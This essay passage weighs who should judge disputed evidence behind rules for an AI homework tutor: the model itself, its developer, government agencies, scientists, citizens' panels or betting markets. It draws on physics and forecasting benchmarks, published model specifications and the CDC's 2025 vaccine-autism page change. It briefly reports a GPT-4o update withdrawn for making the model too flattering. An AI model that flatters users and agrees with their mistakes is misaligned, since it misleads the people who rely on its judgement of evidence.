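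Whoever supplies the estimate can change what the parties agree to without changing anyone's values. With the scores used earlier, the parties choose hints first at any credence between 0.2 and 0.8. A company selling a tutor built around full solutions would like the school's credence to be 0.85. If an honest reading of the evidence gives 0.78, a small exaggeration is enough to change the rule, but it does the pupils little harm, because full solutions then have an expected score of 7.8, compared with 8 for hints first. If an honest reading gives 0.3, the same claim of 0.85 harms them much more, because full solutions have an expected score of only 3.

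In the middle of the range, even large errors don't change the agreement. A judge could report 0.35 when the evidence supports 0.65, and the agreement would still be hints first, because it scores well in each state. If it scored only 5.5 in each state, it would be the best choice only between 0.45 and 0.55, and the judge would have much more power over the agreement.

### The AI system as judge

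The AI system itself is an obvious candidate. Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition gives it this role by having the parties know "everything the AI knew". A current model can read every published trial in an afternoon, including those in languages that nobody at the school speaks, and any parent can ask it to explain its reasoning.

Recent results in physics support this choice. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access and the ability to write and run programs, got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of these answers initially disagreed with the experts' solutions, but when the experts checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions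 and Astra's answers were correct.

If the experts' answers had been final, Chandra and colleagues would have counted correct work as mistakes. But they did not assume Astra was right either. The experts could recheck a calculation, and the disagreement gave them a reason to do so. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and probably nobody would have rechecked them.

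Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly rejected two others as impossible. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper for one problem, but used the paper's initial data instead of the question's. A system reading education research could similarly find an excellent trial and overlook that its pupils were much older than the school's. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through the rest. A mistake about how pupils learn could likewise affect every rule the parties consider.

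Models did worse in another test of theoretical physics. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if a theory's conditions changed. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the derivations and, without outside help, between 19% and 74% of the problems on changed theories. Tools raised the scores of four models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two papers' results don't conflict, because they used different problems and Chandra and colleagues marked only final answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues also had marking schemes for the steps. A school that has to justify a rule to Ruth needs an argument she can follow, and a model can reach the right number without giving one.

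Forecasting is closer to the school's problem than physics is, because the answer does not follow from the question. Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

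In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of models and people. After adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those scores are a poor guide to the current gap.

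A model may also score well on average across hundreds of questions but be weak in one subject. Before relying on a model's estimate about the tutor, the school could ask it to predict the results of education trials that researchers have finished but not yet published. The accuracy of thirty such predictions would be better evidence of its judgement about teaching than hundreds of correct answers in physics.

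Even a very accurate model would have disadvantages as the only judge. If thousands of schools ask the same model and it misreads the trials, they will all repeat its mistake, and there may be no school doing anything different to reveal it. A head teacher's misreading would harm only one school, and others may read the trials correctly. The tutor would also be a strange choice to estimate the benefits of its own full solutions, since the company that sells it also trained it.

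### The developer's influence

Developers influence a model's estimates by choosing what it learns from and which answers to reward, even if they never give an opinion about full solutions. It may be better to make this role explicit and hold the developer responsible for the estimate, since a developer, unlike a model, can be sued. A developer can also compare results from hundreds of schools and correct a mistake in all of them at once.

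The obvious objection to letting the developer judge the evidence is that it has something to sell. Outsiders often have to rely on what a company says about its own product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A school that asks the maker of an AI tutor whether giving students full solutions helps them learn is in a similar position.

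The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* compares the powers of AI developers to those of a state's executive, legislature and courts. The comparison applies to disputed facts because a company can write the rule about them, train the model to follow it, and decide whether a particular answer broke it. Someone who thinks the answer was wrong may have nobody outside the company to appeal to.

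Companies have at least published some of these rules. OpenAI (2025) told its models, in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". Where there are several significant views, the models should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

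That phrase combines the consensus standard with the evidence standard but leaves open which to follow when they conflict. The result of a strong new trial may be well supported before many researchers have accepted it. The rule is also only a default. OpenAI let other companies that build on its models instruct those models to argue for one side, within limits on deception. However, it ruled out customization that would introduce bias where users expect objectivity, as in ChatGPT.

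OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger October revision that reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

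In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another passage from OpenAI's October revision, which instructs a model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. The model may raise these points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Dworkin made much the same point about hypothetical agreements. A model may therefore tell Ruth about the appendix and predict that it will change her mind, but may not act as if she had already changed it. The instruction protects Ruth when she is the user, but it protects her less if the school uses the model's prediction to justify a rule that she has to live with.

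In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence and sound reasoning, even if this puts Claude in tension with official scientific or government bodies. This is an evidence standard under which Claude itself judges the evidence. Claude can therefore keep to a well-supported finding after an agency abandons it, but it could also reject an agency's correct finding if it has misread the evidence.

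Models also don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) argues that significant gaps remain between developers' specifications and their models' behavior, and cites an April 2025 GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after finding it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Such a model is a particularly bad judge of evidence because it tends to agree with people's mistakes.

It can be hard to check a developer's rules without relying on the developer's own judgement again. OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four possible answers to each of a set of prompts, and compared their rankings with those a reasoning model produced from OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI warned that the result would depend partly on which model did the ranking, and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how this model interpreted the Spec.

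### Governments and the vaccine page

Government bodies already judge evidence about medicines, bridges and food. They can employ specialists and demand data that companies would prefer to keep private. Courts can review their decisions, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of them. A government body looks much more accountable than a company or a model. But politicians may also want a particular answer, and they often choose who runs these bodies.

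In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that US federal agencies buy. It requires the models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma they should not favour. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts, ask suppliers for documents about how their models work, and give users a way to report answers that break the rules. A supplier that loses its contract for not complying may have to pay for removing the system.

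The requirement of truthfulness is hard to object to, but someone has to decide whether a model has met it. The agency that bought the model will usually decide first. A change at another part of the federal government that November showed why this could be a problem.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had told parents for years that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025, it changed its web page to say that this claim is not evidence-based because studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk and a note that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

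The change did not follow a scientific discovery. Large studies had repeatedly found no link, including a 2019 study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that covered more than 650,000 Danish children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organisations objected to the new page.

In its new argument, the CDC confuses proof with credence. No study can rule out an effect too rare or too small for it to detect, so one could make the same complaint about almost any claim that something is harmless. The evidence standard requires only a credence, and the studies support a very low credence in a link.

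An AI system reading the new page should therefore treat it as evidence about the CDC more than about vaccines. A warning is evidence of danger only if its source is more likely to issue it when the danger is real. In an invented example, an AI system starts with a probability of 0.01 that a product is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 99. If an agency's scientists are 20 times as likely to issue a warning when a product is dangerous as when it is safe, their warning raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 0.17. If a politician already convinced of the danger would order the warning either way, the probability should stay at 0.01.

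This is hard for a model, because it has to work out why a page changed. A model that deferred to government health websites would have changed its answer that November, while one that followed the scientific consensus would not. Researchers can test which of these a model does by giving it the old page, the new page or neither, and comparing the credences it reports. They could also attribute the new page to an unknown organisation, to see whether the CDC's name influences the model more than the page's argument does.

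The two documents could easily conflict. If the health department bought a model under the July order, an answer that vaccines do not cause autism would agree with the research but contradict the department's own agency. An official judging whether the answer was truthful would then have a strong interest in the result. Voters can eventually replace a government that misuses this power, but a parent with a vaccination appointment next week needs a truthful answer before then.

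### Scientists and citizens

Scientific institutions did better than the government in the vaccine case. They have many independent members, established ways of criticizing one another's work, and less to gain from pleasing a minister. Researchers have not reached a consensus about the tutor, but the school could ask them for a credence instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" for outcomes with at least a 66% probability and "very likely" for those with at least 90%. Education researchers could use a similar scale to report on full solutions, and publish the range of their individual estimates alongside the average.

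Scientists have interests too. A researcher who has spent ten years defending a theory of learning may be slow to abandon it, and software companies pay for some of the research on their products. Parents also cannot vote researchers out of office. The IPCC partly makes up for this lack of accountability by having governments approve the summary of each report line by line. That makes it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it also lets them soften sentences they dislike. A scientific body's independence becomes less valuable as outsiders gain more control over it.

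A citizens' panel has the opposite strengths. Its members come from the public and usually have no financial interest in the outcome, so other people may accept their conclusions more easily. But they cannot master a research literature in a weekend and they depend on whoever writes their briefing, so it would be unwise to ask 40 parents to work out the probability that full solutions help.

A panel could be more useful questioning the people who produce the estimate. Jurors do not run DNA tests, but they can decide whether to believe the person who ran them. Parents on a panel could ask researchers why they left out some pupils, who paid for the trial, and what result would have changed their minds. The parents could also decide whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed harm, a question on which scientists have no special authority.

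### Betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would use betting markets to judge the evidence. His proposal, *futarchy*, has the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if market prices implied that it would raise that measure. This resembles minimal idealization, because the market corrects voters' predictions but not their values.

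The school could try it on a small scale. Suppose parents vote to judge the tutor by pupils' average exam mark next summer. One contract pays £1 per mark if the school adopts full solutions, and another pays £1 per mark if it adopts hints first. If the school does not adopt the rule named in a contract, its trades are void and everyone gets their money back. If the contract for full solutions trades at £61 and the other at £64, traders expect pupils to score three marks higher on average under hints first, so the school adopts it.

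The market rewards people for finding mistakes. Ruth's neighbour, who noticed that the pupils in the school's trial were already ahead, could profit by betting that full solutions will do worse than the price implies. She would not need to persuade a committee to listen. Hanson also argues that attempts to manipulate a price can make it more accurate, because informed traders can profit by betting against the manipulator.

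That requires enough informed traders. Few people would study a market about one school's homework. A software company might accept losing £5,000 to push up the price of full solutions if this won it a contract worth £50,000. Wealthy parents would also have more influence than poor ones, even if they knew no more about teaching.

A deeper objection, from the writer Dynomight, is that conditional prices need not measure what a decision would cause. Suppose traders know that the school will adopt full solutions only if it receives a grant for extra teachers, and that the teachers would raise the average mark from 60 to 70. The price conditional on full solutions will then be £70 and the price conditional on hints first will be £60, even if the choice between them makes no difference to marks. A school that followed these prices would mistake the effect of the extra teachers for an effect of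 full solutions.

One remedy is to make some decisions at random and cancel the bets on the rest. The grant could not then explain the difference in price, because the rule would no longer depend on it. But if only one decision in 20 is random, traders will get their money back on the other 19 and have little reason to research carefully. The remedy suits a developer working with hundreds of schools better than a school making one choice.

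Markets also need somebody to settle the bets, which is easy when the outcome is an exam mark. But a bet on whether infant vaccines cause autism would bring back the dispute about the CDC, since traders would be predicting what the judge will announce. A price also comes without reasons, so Ruth might learn that "hints first" trades at £64 without learning anything she could examine or explain to her son. On the evidence standard, that matters even if the price is accurate.

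### The mass of an electron

Arbital suggests that people who disagree about an answer may still be able to agree on how to find it. In its example, two honest scientists disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and Nannikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants to program the other's figure into an AI system, and neither would be happy with 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ as a compromise. They are right to refuse it because Millikan's figure is correct, which makes the compromise a thousand times too small.

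Both sides of a disagreement might accept a system that starts with a preference for simpler hypotheses, updates on the evidence using probability theory, and reports whatever conclusion follows. Each side expects the method to support its own answer. Arbital adds that this is easier to agree on before the system has produced an answer, or if the system does not reveal it.

Before anyone had run a trial, Ruth and her neighbour could have agreed on how to weigh the results. Now that people know about the Turkish trial, they can predict which conclusion each method will lead to, and they may choose a method for its conclusion. A proposal to count only experiments that compare an AI tutor's answers with its hints is now in effect a vote against full solutions, and a proposal to include the older experiments with worked solutions is a vote for them.

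Keeping the estimate secret would prevent this, but then Ruth could not object to it. The school could instead settle on the method first, then publish the estimate with the evidence and calculations behind it.

Millikan and Nannikan's disagreement is also easy to resolve, because both trust experiments. Some disputes about method are nearly as easy. Suppose one parent begins with odds of 1 to 4 that full solutions help and another with odds of 4 to 1. If both agree that a certain result is three times as likely if full solutions help, three independent trials with that result multiply each parent's odds by 27. This brings their credences closer together, with the doubtful parent's rising from 0.2 to about 0.87 and the hopeful parent's from 0.8 to about 0.99.

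Now suppose that the doubtful parent thinks exam-based trials provide no evidence about learning and that only experienced teachers can judge it. For this parent, the result is equally likely whether or not full solutions help, so the three trials leave the credence at 0.2, and 300 trials would too. Arbital's method doesn't resolve this dispute, because the parents disagree about how strongly the evidence bears on the question. Even the preference for simplicity can be controversial, since a hypothesis that is short in one person's terms may be long in another's. The choice of terms would hardly matter with enough data, but schools have to decide with very little.

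The parents could test the methods themselves. They might list 20 older questions about teaching whose answers they both now accept, and check whether early trials or teachers' opinions had more often been right. They would then be arguing about questions on which they have less at stake. The test fails if one parent thinks researchers have corrupted the whole record, because the parents then have no agreed answers to test the methods against.

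They could also apply both methods and check whether the choice between them changes the rule. If the trials give a credence of 0.3 and the teachers' reports give 0.6, giving hints first is best either way, and the parents don't have to agree on which method is right. If the methods give 0.1 and 0.6, they lead to different rules. The school then needs someone with the authority to decide, and it cannot truthfully tell the losing side that they had agreed to the method.

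### The chance to object

It is tempting to give the final decision to whichever judge is most accurate. But a slightly less accurate judge may produce better results if people can challenge it. Suppose that one judge is right 90% of the time and hears no appeals. Another is right 85% of the time, and its appeals process corrects half of its mistakes while wrongly overturning 2% of its correct decisions:

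Right after appeals: 0.85 − (0.02 × 0.85) + (0.5 × 0.15) ≈ 0.91

The appeals process makes up the difference, but it would make things worse if the people hearing appeals understood the evidence less well than the judge did, a danger that grows as AI systems improve. The physics experts could tell that Astra was right because they could redo the calculations. A panel of parents could not check a statistical model of how pupils learn in the same way, so it would need help from a specialist or from another company's AI system.

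An average score can also hide a conflict of interest. Two judges may both be right 90% of the time, but if one is a software company whose mistakes all favour its own product, those mistakes will add up over many decisions instead of cancelling out. The school should therefore ask which way a judge tends to be wrong, as well as how often.

Ruth can make a useful objection even if the tutor is a better forecaster than she is. She might know that half the class shares a login, so the tutor's records don't show who asked for what. The school can benefit from such knowledge only if it publishes the reasons for its estimate and names someone without a stake in the tutor to answer objections.

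Hearing all the objections in full could take longer than the school year. The school could record every objection but reopen the decision only for those that might move the credence below 0.2 or above 0.8. The neighbour's discovery about the trial moved her credence to 0.4, so the school would correct its estimate and keep the hints.
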